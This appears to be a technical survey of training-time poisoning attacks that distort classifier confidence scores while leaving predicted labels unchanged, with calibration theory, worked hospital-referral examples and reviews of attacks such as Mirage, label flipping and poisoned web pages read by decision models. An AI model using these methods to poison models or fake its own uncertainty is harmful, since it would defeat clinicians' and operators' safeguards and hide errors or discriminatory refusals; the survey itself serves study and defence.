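# Training-time poisoning that distorts model confidence without changing predicted labels

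## Confidence scores, calibration and the attacker's aim

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers also report a confidence score, which is the probability the model assigns to its chosen label. Many systems use this score to decide whether to act on the label, withhold an answer or hand the case to a person. Poisoning means tampering with a model's training so that the finished model behaves as an attacker wishes. Most research on poisoning concerns attackers who want wrong labels, but a smaller body of work, mostly from 2021 onwards, concerns attackers who want to distort the confidence scores, raising or lowering them while keeping the labels and accuracy almost the same.

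A hospital might use a classifier to sort incoming referrals into "urgent", "routine" and "no action", with a confidence threshold of 80%. When confidence reaches the threshold, the software books the patient according to the label; otherwise, a clinician reads the referral. Every month, somebody compares a sample of the labels with what the patients turned out to need. This audit would show the usual accuracy whether an attacker had inflated or deflated the confidence scores. Inflated scores would let more doubtful referrals bypass clinicians, while deflated scores would leave clinicians reading referrals that the software could have handled.

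### From raw scores to confidence

For each of $K$ possible labels the model computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k(x)$, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. The argmax prediction is the label with the largest probability, $\hat y(x)=\arg\max_k p_k(x)$, and the confidence is that probability, $c(x)=\max_k p_k(x)$.

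Suppose a referral gets raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three labels. At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the prediction is "urgent" at 67% confidence and a clinician reads the file. At $T=0.5$ the confidence rises to 87% and the software acts alone. At $T=2$ the confidence drops to 51%. The label is "urgent" in all three cases. For any set of scores, changing $T$ leaves the label the same, because dividing all the scores by one positive number cannot change their order. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes this property as accuracy-preserving.

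### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Few cases share exactly the same score, so researchers sort $N$ test cases into $B$ bins of similar confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|I_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(I_b)-\mathrm{conf}(I_b)\bigr|$$

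Here $I_b$ is the set of cases in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of them that the model labelled correctly, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their mean confidence. ECE discards the direction of the error. Signed ECE keeps it:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\pm}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|I_b|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(I_b)-\mathrm{conf}(I_b)\bigr)$$

A negative value means overconfidence and a positive value means underconfidence. The sum equals overall accuracy minus mean confidence, so it does not depend on the bins. A model that is highly overconfident on half its cases and underconfident by the same amount on the rest can therefore score zero.

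Ordinary ECE allows a milder form of the same cancellation, because overconfidence and underconfidence can offset each other within a bin. *Chinese Decision* (2026), which presents a family of language models for single-step decisions, reports an ECE of 0.28% when all subject domains are pooled, but 1.1% to 4.0% within each domain, because errors of opposite sign fell in the same bins. No attacker was involved, but someone who inflated confidence for one group of patients and deflated it for another could keep the pooled ECE low in the same way.

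The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It compares the whole set of probabilities with the truth, case by case:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_k(x_i)-o_{ik}\bigr)^2$$

where $o_{ik}$ is 1 for the true label of case $i$ and 0 for the others. Complete certainty in the right label costs 0, and complete certainty in a wrong one costs 2. For the referral above, moving from $T=1$ to $T=0.5$ improves the Brier score from 0.18 to 0.03 if "urgent" was correct, and worsens it from 1.02 to 1.53 if the correct label was "routine". The score mixes calibration with accuracy. When the labels stay fixed, though, any change in it must come from the probabilities.

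Engineers also use temperature to repair miscalibrated models. In post-hoc recalibration, they choose the value of $T$ that best fits held-out labelled data and leave the rest of the model unchanged. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) recovered a temperature of about 2.13 for one small image classifier. That temperature had cut ECE from 14.8% to 2.3% without changing any top labels.

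### Decisions that depend on the score

In selective prediction, the system answers if its confidence score $c(x)$ is at least a threshold $\theta$ and otherwise abstains. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, give the example of a standard image classifier that errs on about 5% of images when it must answer them all, and on about 0.5% when it answers only the 80% on which it is most confident. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. The area under that curve (AURC) summarizes how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, and a lower value is better.

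Deferral applies the same comparison but sends low-scoring cases to a clinician or a more capable model. In the cascades that *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) examines, a small model's answer stands if its highest softmax probability reaches a threshold, and a large model answers otherwise. Operators usually fix the threshold before deployment, for instance by choosing the value that defers a target share of clean validation cases, as *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes. A general fall in confidence then causes more cases to be deferred, which adds work for the clinician or larger model.

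Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to catch inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a veterinary record among the hospital's referrals. Softmax still divides a total probability of 1 among the known labels for such an input. The simplest detector rejects an input when $c(x)$ falls below a cut-off, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs produce low confidence. That assumption is fragile. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), changing only the temperature raised a model's mean confidence on OOD inputs from 0.38 to 0.94, with predicted labels and test accuracy unchanged. A detector with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject an input with confidence 0.38 but accept one with confidence 0.94.

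Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single label. In the basic version, the operator computes $1-p_y$ for the true label $y$ of each held-out labelled case and chooses $\hat q$ so that about 90% of these values are at or below it. For a new case, the system returns every label with $1-p_k(x)\le\hat q$. If new cases resemble the held-out ones, the set contains the true label about 90% of the time. A larger set signals more uncertainty. "Coverage" here has a second meaning, the share of sets that contain the true label. *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (2026) tests the method in systems where several parties answer questions jointly and some of them are malicious. On one dataset of questions, an attack on a plain average of all the parties' scores lowered coverage from 90.1% to 83.9% and reduced the mean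 set size from 1.41 labels to 1.23, so the sets signalled more certainty while missing the true label more often.

### What the attacker changes

Let $p$ be the probabilities from the model that honest training would have produced, and $\tilde p$ those from the poisoned one, with confidences $c$ and $\tilde c$. The attacker wants

$$\arg\max_k \tilde p_k(x)=\arg\max_k p_k(x)\quad\text{for almost every } x,$$

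$$\tilde c(x)>c(x)\ \text{ or }\ \tilde c(x)<c(x)\quad\text{for } x\in S,$$

where $S$ is the set of inputs whose confidence the attacker cares about. The first condition is stricter than unchanged accuracy. A model can swap some right answers for wrong ones and an equal number of wrong for right, and its accuracy will not move. Two honest training runs with different random seeds also disagree on some inputs, so a poisoning experiment that reports only accuracy leaves open how many individual labels the attack itself changed.

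Raising a model's confidence doesn't necessarily make it overconfident, meaning more confident than it is accurate. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) ran an attack designed to raise confidence on an image model that was 93.5% accurate but only 88.2% confident on average. Because the model started out underconfident, its ECE improved from 0.064 to 0.043. If a study reports only ECE, a successful attack can therefore look like a fix to the model's calibration.

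The set $S$ may contain every input, which suits an attacker who wants to disable a safeguard entirely. It may also be very small. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) defines targeted poisoning as an attempt to alter the prediction for one test input or a small fixed group of them. An attack on confidence can be targeted in the same way, for example at one patient, one loan applicant or one kind of unfamiliar image. Attacks on small sets are harder to notice because they barely change average calibration. A backdoor makes the change depend on a trigger, a pattern that the attacker can add to an input later.

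How much an attacker can distort a model's confidence depends on their access. An attacker with access only to the training data can add or alter examples, but must wait for someone else to train on them. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), which covers ordinary label-changing backdoors, specifies that the attacker cannot control the training procedure or the network's architecture, or access the model's internals after training. An attacker inside the training process can also change how the model learns. A dishonest participant in federated learning, where many devices jointly train a shared model, can do this, and *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack in that setting. The model's owner has the most freedom, since nobody else needs to see how the training went. Mirage, a method in Rabanser's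 doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), uses that freedom to make the model artificially uncertain about chosen inputs.

The motives for raising confidence differ from those for lowering it. Galil and El-Yaniv imagine a lender that grants loans only to the applicants about whom its model is most confident. Someone who wants the lender to fail would raise the model's confidence on applicants who are going to default, and monitoring accuracy would not detect the change. Overconfidence can also be used defensively. *Confidently Wrong* studies model inversion, in which an outsider reconstructs private training data by probing a model. The jump in OOD confidence described above cut one inversion attack's success from 90% to 56%. An owner who cares about privacy might therefore accept, or even seek, a model whose confidence is useless for detecting OOD inputs.

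An attacker may lower a model's confidence to trigger the fallback for uncertain cases. A vandal may want to overload the hospital's clinicians, and a customer may want the expensive model to answer a question that the cheaper one could have handled. The model's owner may want an excuse to refuse service. Rabanser warns that manipulated uncertainty can deny service or hide errors while accuracy stays high. A bank that does not want to lend to some group could let its model give low confidence scores to everyone in that group, then justify each refusal as caution.

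### Attacks on the input after training

The idea of attacking confidence while leaving the label unchanged comes from research on test-time attacks, in which the attacker makes small changes to each input of an unpoisoned model. A test-time attacker can check the label after every change and undo the change if the label is different. A poisoner cannot check future inputs this way and must produce the effect through training. However, the poisoner only has to act once, and the model then gives distorted scores to ordinary users whose inputs have not been altered.

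Galil and El-Yaniv introduced the idea in 2021. Their attack lowers confidence on images that the model classifies correctly and raises it on those it gets wrong, and it shrinks any change that would flip the label. On ResNet50, a common image classifier, AURC (multiplied by 1,000) rose from 69.9 to 436.9 while accuracy stayed at exactly 76.01%. This result somewhat overstates the attack's effectiveness, because the attackers designed their changes on ten other ResNet50 models. On EfficientNetB0, which has a different architecture, AURC rose from 69.1 to 185.1 at the same attack strength. With full access to EfficientNetB0, the attack shifted confidence scores so that nearly all of the 20% most confident answers were wrong. The method needs the true label of every image, or a good guess at it, which limits its use on a large scale.

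Obadinma, Zhu and Guo attacked the calibration of a ResNet that was 88.1% accurate on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and had an ECE of 0.052. Lowering the model's confidence raised the ECE to 0.540. Raising confidence increased the ECE only to 0.124, because mean confidence was already 91.6% and could not rise much further. Lowering confidence on right answers and raising it on wrong ones brought the ECE to 0.606. From a starting confidence of about 90%, lowering confidence by ten points took 8.5 queries to the model on average, while raising it by ten points took 36.5.

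Later test-time attacks targeted the gates that act on the confidence score, and these attacks often change the label too. Gu and colleagues made slight changes to images so that a small model on a local device would pass them to a shared cloud service. The share it passed on rose from 46.3% to 99.9%, enough to overload a service already near capacity, but many of the small model's labels also changed. Liu and colleagues placed a specially computed border around images, which lowered a weak model's confidence and sent nearly all queries to a strong one at the provider's expense. In a cascade set to defer 10% of its queries, this raised accuracy on one benchmark from 74.4% to 89.7%, though the test set had only 117 images.

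Language models can also state their confidence in words, for example by writing "80%" after an answer. This number is generated text and need not match the probabilities inside the model. It can be inaccurate even without an attack. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model stated about 50% confidence on average and was right about 37% of the time. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for small rewordings of a question that would lower the stated confidence. Their best attacks cut it by up to 30% on average, but the attacks often changed the answers too. Random word swaps, deletions and substitutions lowered stated confidence by an average of 7.6 points across the models and tasks in their main comparison, and changed 42% of the answers that had been correct. The models were Llama-3-8B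 and GPT-3.5-turbo, both long since superseded. The results show that stated confidence is easy to disturb, but give little evidence on whether an attacker can do so while keeping the answer fixed.

In this literature, "poisoning" can also mean misleading text that a finished model reads. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, report that "poisoned" web pages raised the mean ECE of four fast decision models from 2.6% to about 36%. The pages contained false comments that the models read at test time, and the attack did not alter their training. It also changed the actions they chose. One model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 36.8%, so most of its calibration error came from answers that had become wrong while confidence stayed high.

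## Theory: how far confidence can move while every label stays the same

A model's confidence on any single input can take almost any value while the label stays the same. Dividing an input's logits by a temperature never changes the label, and a model's owner could pick a separate temperature $T(x)$ for every input. As $T(x)$ shrinks towards 0, confidence rises towards 1. As $T(x)$ grows, confidence falls towards $1/K$, where all $K$ labels are equally likely. Confidence can take every value between these two limits. With the hospital's three labels, the owner could give each referral any confidence between 33% and 100% without changing its label.

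Fixed labels therefore barely limit the scores. An attack's effect on decisions, and whether it shows up in a calibration measure, depend on how the new scores relate to the old ones.

### One set of labels, five sets of scores

Suppose an unpoisoned model labels 1,000 cases. It gives 800 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 760 of those labels are right. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 0.60, and 120 of those are right. Accuracy is 88%, and ECE is 0 because each group's accuracy equals its confidence. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the system answers the first 800 cases, making 40 errors, and defers the other 200.

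An attacker now changes the scores and leaves all 1,000 labels alone. The table compares four ways of doing so.

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Signed ECE | Cases answered | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.95 for 800, 0.60 for 200 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 40 |
| Inflated | 0.99 for 800, 0.90 for 200 | 0.092 | −0.092 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Deflated | 0.75 for 800, 0.55 for 200 | 0.17 | +0.17 | 0 | 0 |
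| Swapped | 0.95 for 800, 0.60 for 200, but partly different cases | 0.16 | 0 | 800 | 120 |
| Flattened | 0.88 for all | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 120 |

Inflation lifts the 200 doubtful cases above the threshold, so people no longer review them, and the errors that get through triple from 40 to 120. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.04 on 80% of cases and 0.30 on the other 20%, which gives an ECE of $0.8\times0.04+0.2\times0.30=0.092$. Deflation sends all 1,000 cases to people, although the model's accuracy is unchanged, and gives an ECE of $0.8\times0.20+0.2\times0.05=0.17$.

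In the swapped model, the attacker lowers the confidence of 80 right answers from 0.95 to 0.60 and raises that of the 80 wrong answers at 0.60 to 0.95. Both groups keep their size, so the histogram of scores is unchanged. Mean confidence is still 0.88, so signed ECE is still 0. But the 800 answered cases now contain all 120 errors, so abstaining raises the error rate on answered cases from 12% to 15%. No other threshold helps, because the model would answer every case with a lower one and none with a higher one. Ordinary ECE does reveal the attack, with a value of 0.16.

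Galil and El-Yaniv treat confidence scores only as a way to rank cases, so the values themselves need not mean anything. On that view, the worst possible attack ranks every wrong answer above every right one. A user of EfficientNetB0 who kept only the most confident 22% of answers would then get only errors. In the example here, the same would happen with the most confident 12%. To approach this through training, a poisoner would have to find an input feature that tends to accompany the model's mistakes.

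The flattened model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain. Gopalan and Hu (2025) make the general point in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. A predictor that assigns everybody the average rate is perfectly calibrated, and so is the best possible predictor, so calibration alone cannot distinguish them. The Brier score also improves when a model separates easy cases from hard ones. If the 1,000 cases have only two possible labels, it worsens from 0.172 for the honest model to 0.211 for the flattened one.

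### Shifts and reorderings

Inflation and deflation shift the confidence scores without changing how the cases rank, so an operator who notices can undo the damage by setting a new threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the inflated model again answers the original 800 cases with 40 errors, and the deflated model does the same at 0.7. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that after any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores, the system accepts the same cases at a given coverage.

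They measure a selective classifier by its gap, which is how far its accuracy on answered cases falls below the accuracy that a perfect ordering would allow at the same coverage. At 80% coverage, a perfect ordering of the 1,000 cases would put no errors among the 800 answered, because 880 of the labels are right. The honest model's gap is 5 percentage points. Inflation and deflation don't change it, but the swap widens it to 15.

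Whether a shift does harm therefore depends on when the operator sets the threshold. An operator who resets it for each new model to defer a fixed share of clean validation cases cancels the shift, even without knowing about it. If the operator instead retrains the model and keeps the old threshold of 0.8, the shift has its full effect.

Recalibration does not fix the swapped model either. Isotonic regression, a common method, fits the best non-decreasing map from score to accuracy. The swapped model is 100% accurate at a score of 0.60 and 85% accurate at 0.95. Because the map cannot decrease, isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives every case a score of 0.88. This produces the flattened model, which has an ECE of 0 but offers no basis for choosing which cases to abstain on.

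A map that can reverse the order of the scores would do better, because the 200 low-scoring cases are now all correct. But this works only because the attacker swapped too many pairs. Swapping 56 pairs instead of 80 leaves both groups exactly 88% correct. The score then carries no information about which answers are wrong, so nothing computed from the score alone can help identify them.

Restoring the order requires information that the score doesn't contain. Rabanser and Papernot compared several methods on CIFAR-100 networks trained without poisoning. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most. Temperature scaling, which recalibrates a model with a single parameter, improved ECE but left the gap largely unchanged.

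### Temperature can change the order

Temperature scaling is nearly a pure shift, though not quite. It always keeps the labels in order within each case, but the order between cases is less secure. Writing the confidence in terms of the gaps between the top logit and the others gives

$$c_T(x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne\hat y}e^{-(z_{\hat y}-z_j)/T}}.$$

With two labels, the sum has a single term, so the case with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature. With three labels, changing the temperature can reorder cases by confidence. For example, at $T=1$ a case with logits (2, 1.9, −10) has confidence 0.525 and ranks below a case with logits (1, 0, 0), which has confidence 0.576. At $T=10$ their confidences are 0.436 and 0.356, so the first ranks above the second. The two confidences are equal at a temperature of about 1.3.

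At low temperatures, confidence depends almost entirely on the gap between the top logit and the runner-up, which is only 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second. At high temperatures, confidence follows the gap between the top logit and the average of all the logits. This gap is larger in the first case because its third logit is so far below the top one. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) uses the same effect. In its experiments, temperature scaling produced smaller sets of candidate labels, which would be impossible if the order across inputs never changed.

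Rabanser and Papernot argue that such reorderings are rare because two cases can tie only at isolated temperatures. Isolated ties are weak evidence for this, because a pair that has crossed stays crossed until its curves meet again, if they ever do. The number of reorderings therefore depends on how many pairs cross anywhere between the old temperature and the new one. Their CIFAR-100 results do support the practical conclusion for temperatures that an engineer would choose to repair calibration, but an attacker may choose a far more extreme temperature.

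### Chow's rule and the price of a false score

The threshold of 0.8 in the example is not arbitrary. It follows from a rule named after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Let a right answer cost 0, a wrong one 1, and a deferral $d$, somewhere in between. If the model's label for $x$ is right with probability $P(x)$, answering costs $1-P(x)$ on average. The cheapest policy is therefore

$$\text{answer if } P(x)\ge 1-d,\qquad\text{otherwise defer.}$$

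*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, also lets correct answers have a cost. If the costs of a correct answer, a rejection and an error are $C_c<C_r<C_e$, the same reasoning gives a threshold of $(C_e-C_r)/(C_e-C_c)$. For example, the threshold is 0.8 if a correct answer costs nothing and a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error.

The rule requires the true probability $P(x)$, but the system has only the model's confidence. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that $P(x)$ is hard to estimate with deep networks. Calibration allows the system to use confidence in place of $P(x)$. Gopalan and Hu illustrate this with a forecast of rain. Someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one on a wet day should carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. A calibrated forecast justifies the same cut-off even if it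 is not the best possible forecast, provided the person has no other information about whether it will rain.

A false confidence $\tilde c(x)$ leads to the wrong decision exactly when the threshold lies between $\tilde c(x)$ and $P(x)$. Each wrong decision adds $|P(x)-(1-d)|$ to the expected loss. In the example, with $d=0.2$, the honest model's 40 errors and 200 deferrals give a total loss of 80. Inflation and flattening each raise the total to 120, the swap raises it to 160, and deflation raises it to 200. Deflation therefore causes the largest loss at this value of $d$, even though it causes no errors.

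Whether a prediction is accepted or rejected depends only on which side of the threshold its score falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about unpoisoned models. At a rejection cost of 0.2, it is enough to know that a probability exceeds 0.8, and learning whether it is above 0.88 or above 0.96 would not change the decision. Most of the inflation in the example therefore gained the attacker nothing. Raising only the 200 doubtful cases, and only from 0.60 to 0.80, lets through the same 120 errors with an ECE of 0.04 instead of 0.092. Lowering the 800 confident cases from 0.95 to 0.81 produces an ECE of 0.112 but changes no decisions.

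ECE still limits the loss from trusting the scores. Compared with the best decisions possible using those same scores, the average extra loss per case is at most the ECE. This is because, when a group of cases shares a score and the threshold falls between that score and the group's accuracy, the accuracy is no farther from the threshold than from the score. The economical inflation reaches this limit exactly, with 40 extra units of loss over 1,000 cases, or 0.04 per case. The limit does not cover loss that arises because the scores no longer separate good answers from bad. The flattened model has an ECE of 0, yet it also loses 40 units more than the honest model, all for this reason.

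### Why small attacks barely move ECE

A simple bound limits how far a targeted attack can move ECE. Let $g_i$ be 1 minus the confidence if case $i$ is right, and 0 minus the confidence if it is wrong. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Bigl|\sum_{i\in I_b}g_i\Bigr|.$$

Changing the confidence of one case takes $g_i$ out of one bin and puts a new value, $\tilde g_i$, into the same bin or another. Neither number is larger than 1 in size, so the whole expression moves by at most $(|g_i|+|\tilde g_i|)/N\le 2/N$. If the attacker alters a share $q$ of the cases and the bins stay fixed,

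$$\bigl|\widetilde{\mathrm{ECE}}-\mathrm{ECE}\bigr|\le 2q.$$

Suppose the attacker lowers the confidence of five correctly labelled patients from 0.95 to 0.60, so that the system defers them. With $q=0.005$, ECE can move by at most 0.01, and in this example it moves from 0 to 0.00225. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 1,000 fresh cases would show an ECE of about 0.01 by chance, so nobody could detect the attack from ECE. For the five patients, the model is 60% confident but always right, a gap of 40 points. Gopalan and Hu describe the same problem without an attacker, in a disease predictor that is calibrated overall but miscalibrated for the few patients with a particular medical history.

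The bound can also be used to check published results. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) used Mirage to lower a CIFAR-100 classifier's confidence on pictures of willows, which made up 1% of the test images. ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.182. If both figures come from the same images and bins, changes confined to the willows could have raised ECE by at most 0.02. The actual rise of 0.116 requires altered results on at least 5.8% of the images, so the training must have disturbed confidence well outside its target.

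The bound depends on how many cases are altered, not on how far each one moves. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example in which half of a population has label 1, so a predictor that gives everybody probability ½ is perfectly calibrated. If the predictor is changed very slightly so that every input gets a different score, the exact ECE, computed without bins, jumps from 0 to almost ½, because each score now picks out a single kind of input whose label is always 0 or always 1. The bound permits this because every case has changed. Using bins largely prevents the problem. So does using smooth calibration error, which *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) analyses and which can change only in proportion to the average movement in confidence. If an attack alters only five patients in 1,000, however, that average is also tiny, so smooth calibration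 error can barely change.

### What altered labels do to an ideal learner

An attacker who can touch only the training data has to make the model learn the false scores. Suppose the model cannot tell apart the inputs in some region, and a share $\pi_k$ of the training examples there carry label $k$. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises the model by $-\log p_k$ whenever an example has label $k$. The average penalty in the region splits into two parts:

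$$-\sum_k\pi_k\log p_k=-\sum_k\pi_k\log\pi_k+\sum_k\pi_k\log\frac{\pi_k}{p_k}.$$

The first part does not depend on the model. The second is never negative and is 0 only when $p_k=\pi_k$ for every label, so the best-fitting model outputs the label frequencies in its training data. Real models fit less well, but *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) proves an approximate version for two labels, in which a model is close to calibrated if no gentle adjustment of its outputs would reduce its loss by much. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the result to many labels. If an attacker has altered the labels, the model becomes calibrated to the altered data.

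Suppose 95% of the examples in a region share a label. If an attacker moves 20% of the region's examples from that label to other classes, the label's share falls to 75%. The prediction stays the same, but confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.75. The attacker can raise confidence by relabelling minority examples with the majority label. Where examples split 60 to 40, relabelling three quarters of the minority changes the split to 90 to 10.

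Relabelling a share $a$ of a region's examples cannot change any label's frequency by more than $a$, so an attacker who wants to move confidence there from $c$ to $\tilde c$ must change at least a share $|\tilde c-c|$ of the region's labels. In the 1,000-case example, if the training data has the same make-up, inflation requires changing 9.2% of all labels and deflation 17%. The two ECE values equal these shares and could not be higher, because if an ideal learner starts out calibrated, its ECE on clean data cannot exceed the share of training labels that the attacker changed. Raising confidence from 0.60 to 0.80 on the doubtful cases alone requires changing 4%. For a target region that holds 0.5% of the data, lowering confidence from 0.95 to 0.60 requires changing only 0.175% of all labels, but that is more than a third of the labels in the region, which anyone who inspected it closely could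 notice.

The number of examples needed is different when the attacker adds new ones instead of relabelling existing ones. Lowering confidence from 0.95 to 0.75 takes about 27 added examples with other labels for every 100 already in the region, while raising it from 0.60 to 0.90 takes 300 added majority-label examples for every 100. An attacker who can only contribute new data will therefore find it much easier to lower confidence than to raise it.

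Indiscriminate noise lowers confidence too. With two labels, let $\eta$ be the honest frequency of one of them, and let somebody flip every label with probability $\rho$. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, give the resulting frequency as

$$\bar\eta=(1-2\rho)\,\eta+\rho,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar\eta-\tfrac12=(1-2\rho)\bigl(\eta-\tfrac12\bigr).$$

As long as $\rho$ is below ½, $\bar\eta$ stays on the same side of ½ as $\eta$, so no predicted label changes. Every confidence moves towards ½ by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change either. Flipping 20% of labels at random turns 0.95 into 0.77 and 0.60 into 0.56, which in the example pushes all 1,000 cases below the threshold. With $C$ labels, *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes uniform noise as a mixture that replaces each $\pi_k$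 by $(1-p)\pi_k+p/C$. The largest frequency stays the largest for any $p$ below 1. Researchers in this field want models that withstand bad labels, so they count an unchanged prediction as a success, but the same equations also describe an attack on confidence.

The opposite effect, inflated confidence, routinely occurs without an attacker. Dataset builders often collect several opinions on each example and publish only the majority verdict. If each of five annotators independently picks the top label 60% of the time, the majority picks it 68% of the time. If each picks it 95% of the time, the majority picks it 99.9% of the time. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analysed this effect in a two-label logistic model, a simple classifier that weights each input feature, with normally distributed inputs. As the amount of data grows, training on the majority votes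 of $m$ annotators recovers the right direction for the weights, and so the right labels, but inflates the scale of the weights roughly in proportion to $\sqrt m$. Training on every individual opinion recovers the right scale. An attacker who resolves ambiguous examples in favour of the majority label would leave data that looks much like an ordinary cleaned dataset.

If the operator draws validation data from the same poisoned pool, the deflated model's scores match the altered labels and its ECE is 0. Measured against those labels, however, its accuracy would be 71% and the inflated model's would be 97%, although both are 88% accurate on clean data. Good calibration on poisoned validation data therefore doesn't rule out poisoning, but an unexplained change in accuracy there might be a sign of it.

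### Where real networks depart from the ideal

The derivation assumes a learner that averages over conflicting labels. Large neural networks can instead fit every training example, including mislabelled ones. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, relabelled 30% of the dogs in a training set as cats and trained a ResNet until it fit every training label. An ideal learner that could recognise dogs but could not tell which were mislabelled would call every dog a dog, with 70% confidence. The ResNet classified roughly 30% of the dogs in the test set as cats. The poisoning therefore caused wrong predictions, which an accuracy check would detect.

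*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022), however, reviews evidence that oversized networks can memorise large amounts of label noise with no increase in test error. If such a network fits the altered examples as isolated exceptions, it may keep its predicted labels and much of its confidence, and the attack would achieve little. The paper also proves that memorised noise leaves the model open to small changes in the input that flip its labels. The outcome probably depends on the pattern of the altered labels, the size of the network and how long it trains.

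A model that is too simple can fail as well, because the guarantee that predicted labels stay the same applies to a model flexible enough to represent the noisy label frequencies exactly. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio, which covers linear classifiers trained with any of a large family of standard losses. It shows that random label noise at any rate above zero can reduce such a classifier to guessing, even on data it could separate perfectly. Strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, makes most standard learners robust again.

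Proven guarantees for real networks are much narrower than the ideal. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) cites one for networks with a single hidden layer whose training stops early. That guarantee covers noise rates up to $1/(4(K-1))$, which is 25% for two labels and under 3% for ten. With ten labels, the ideal learner keeps its predictions under uniform noise of up to 90%. Rabanser and colleagues attack by changing the training objective. They mention label flipping as an alternative, but expect it to be harder to tune and more likely to reduce accuracy.

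### Lemma 4.1: editing the network directly

The owner of a model does not need to go through the data. Lemma 4.1 in *Confidential Guardian* concerns a network $f$ that turns an input into a list of logits. Let $S$ be a box in the space of inputs, defined by a lower and an upper limit on some of the features, such as age between 60 and 70 and blood pressure within a certain range. For any list $v$ of non-negative constants, one per label, the lemma states that it is possible to build a network $f'$ with

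$$f'(x)=f(x)\ \text{ for } x\notin S,\qquad f'(x)=f(x)+v\ \text{ for } x\in S.$$

The proof adds a few neurons that detect whether each chosen feature lies within its limits. Other neurons combine these signals, carry the result to the last layer and scale it to produce $v$.

The statement is slightly too strong if taken literally. The network in the proof is a continuous function of its input, so its logits cannot jump by $v$ at the edge of the box, and the change must be only partial in a band near the edge. This flaw has little practical importance because the owner can make the band as thin as necessary and place it so that no example in a given dataset falls inside.

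A more serious problem is that the lemma does not guarantee unchanged labels. Suppose three referrals fall inside the box, and the owner adds the same constants, $v=(0,1,0)$, to each one's logits for "urgent", "routine" and "no action". A referral with logits (3, 0, 0) stays "urgent", and its confidence falls from 91% to 84%, as intended. One with logits (0.5, 0, 0) changes from "urgent" to "routine". One with logits (0, 3, 0) was already "routine", and its confidence rises from 91% to 96%. If all the constants are equal, neither labels nor confidence change, because softmax depends only on differences between logits.

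Keeping the labels takes an additional condition. If the honest model predicts label $k$ for an input $x$ in the box, the prediction survives when

$$v_j-v_k<z_k(x)-z_j(x)\quad\text{for every other label } j.$$

The boost to any rival label must be smaller than the predicted label's lead. To keep every predicted label in the box unchanged, this must hold even for the input with the smallest lead. If the boundary between two predictions runs through the box, some inputs have almost no lead, and any $v$ that shifts those two labels by different amounts will flip some of them. With only two labels, adding constants always pushes the odds in one direction, so it cannot lower confidence both for applicants a bank's model would approve and for those it would refuse. The separate temperature for each input described at the start of this section has neither problem.

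Rabanser and colleagues call the construction cumbersome, since finer control over confidence takes more neurons, and they do not use it for their attack. Mirage instead trains the model towards chosen probabilities that give the true label a small lead. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, a target lead of 0.15 kept accuracy on the willows at 92%. With a target lead of zero, meaning equal probability for every label, accuracy fell to 6%.

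## Experiments that change only the training data

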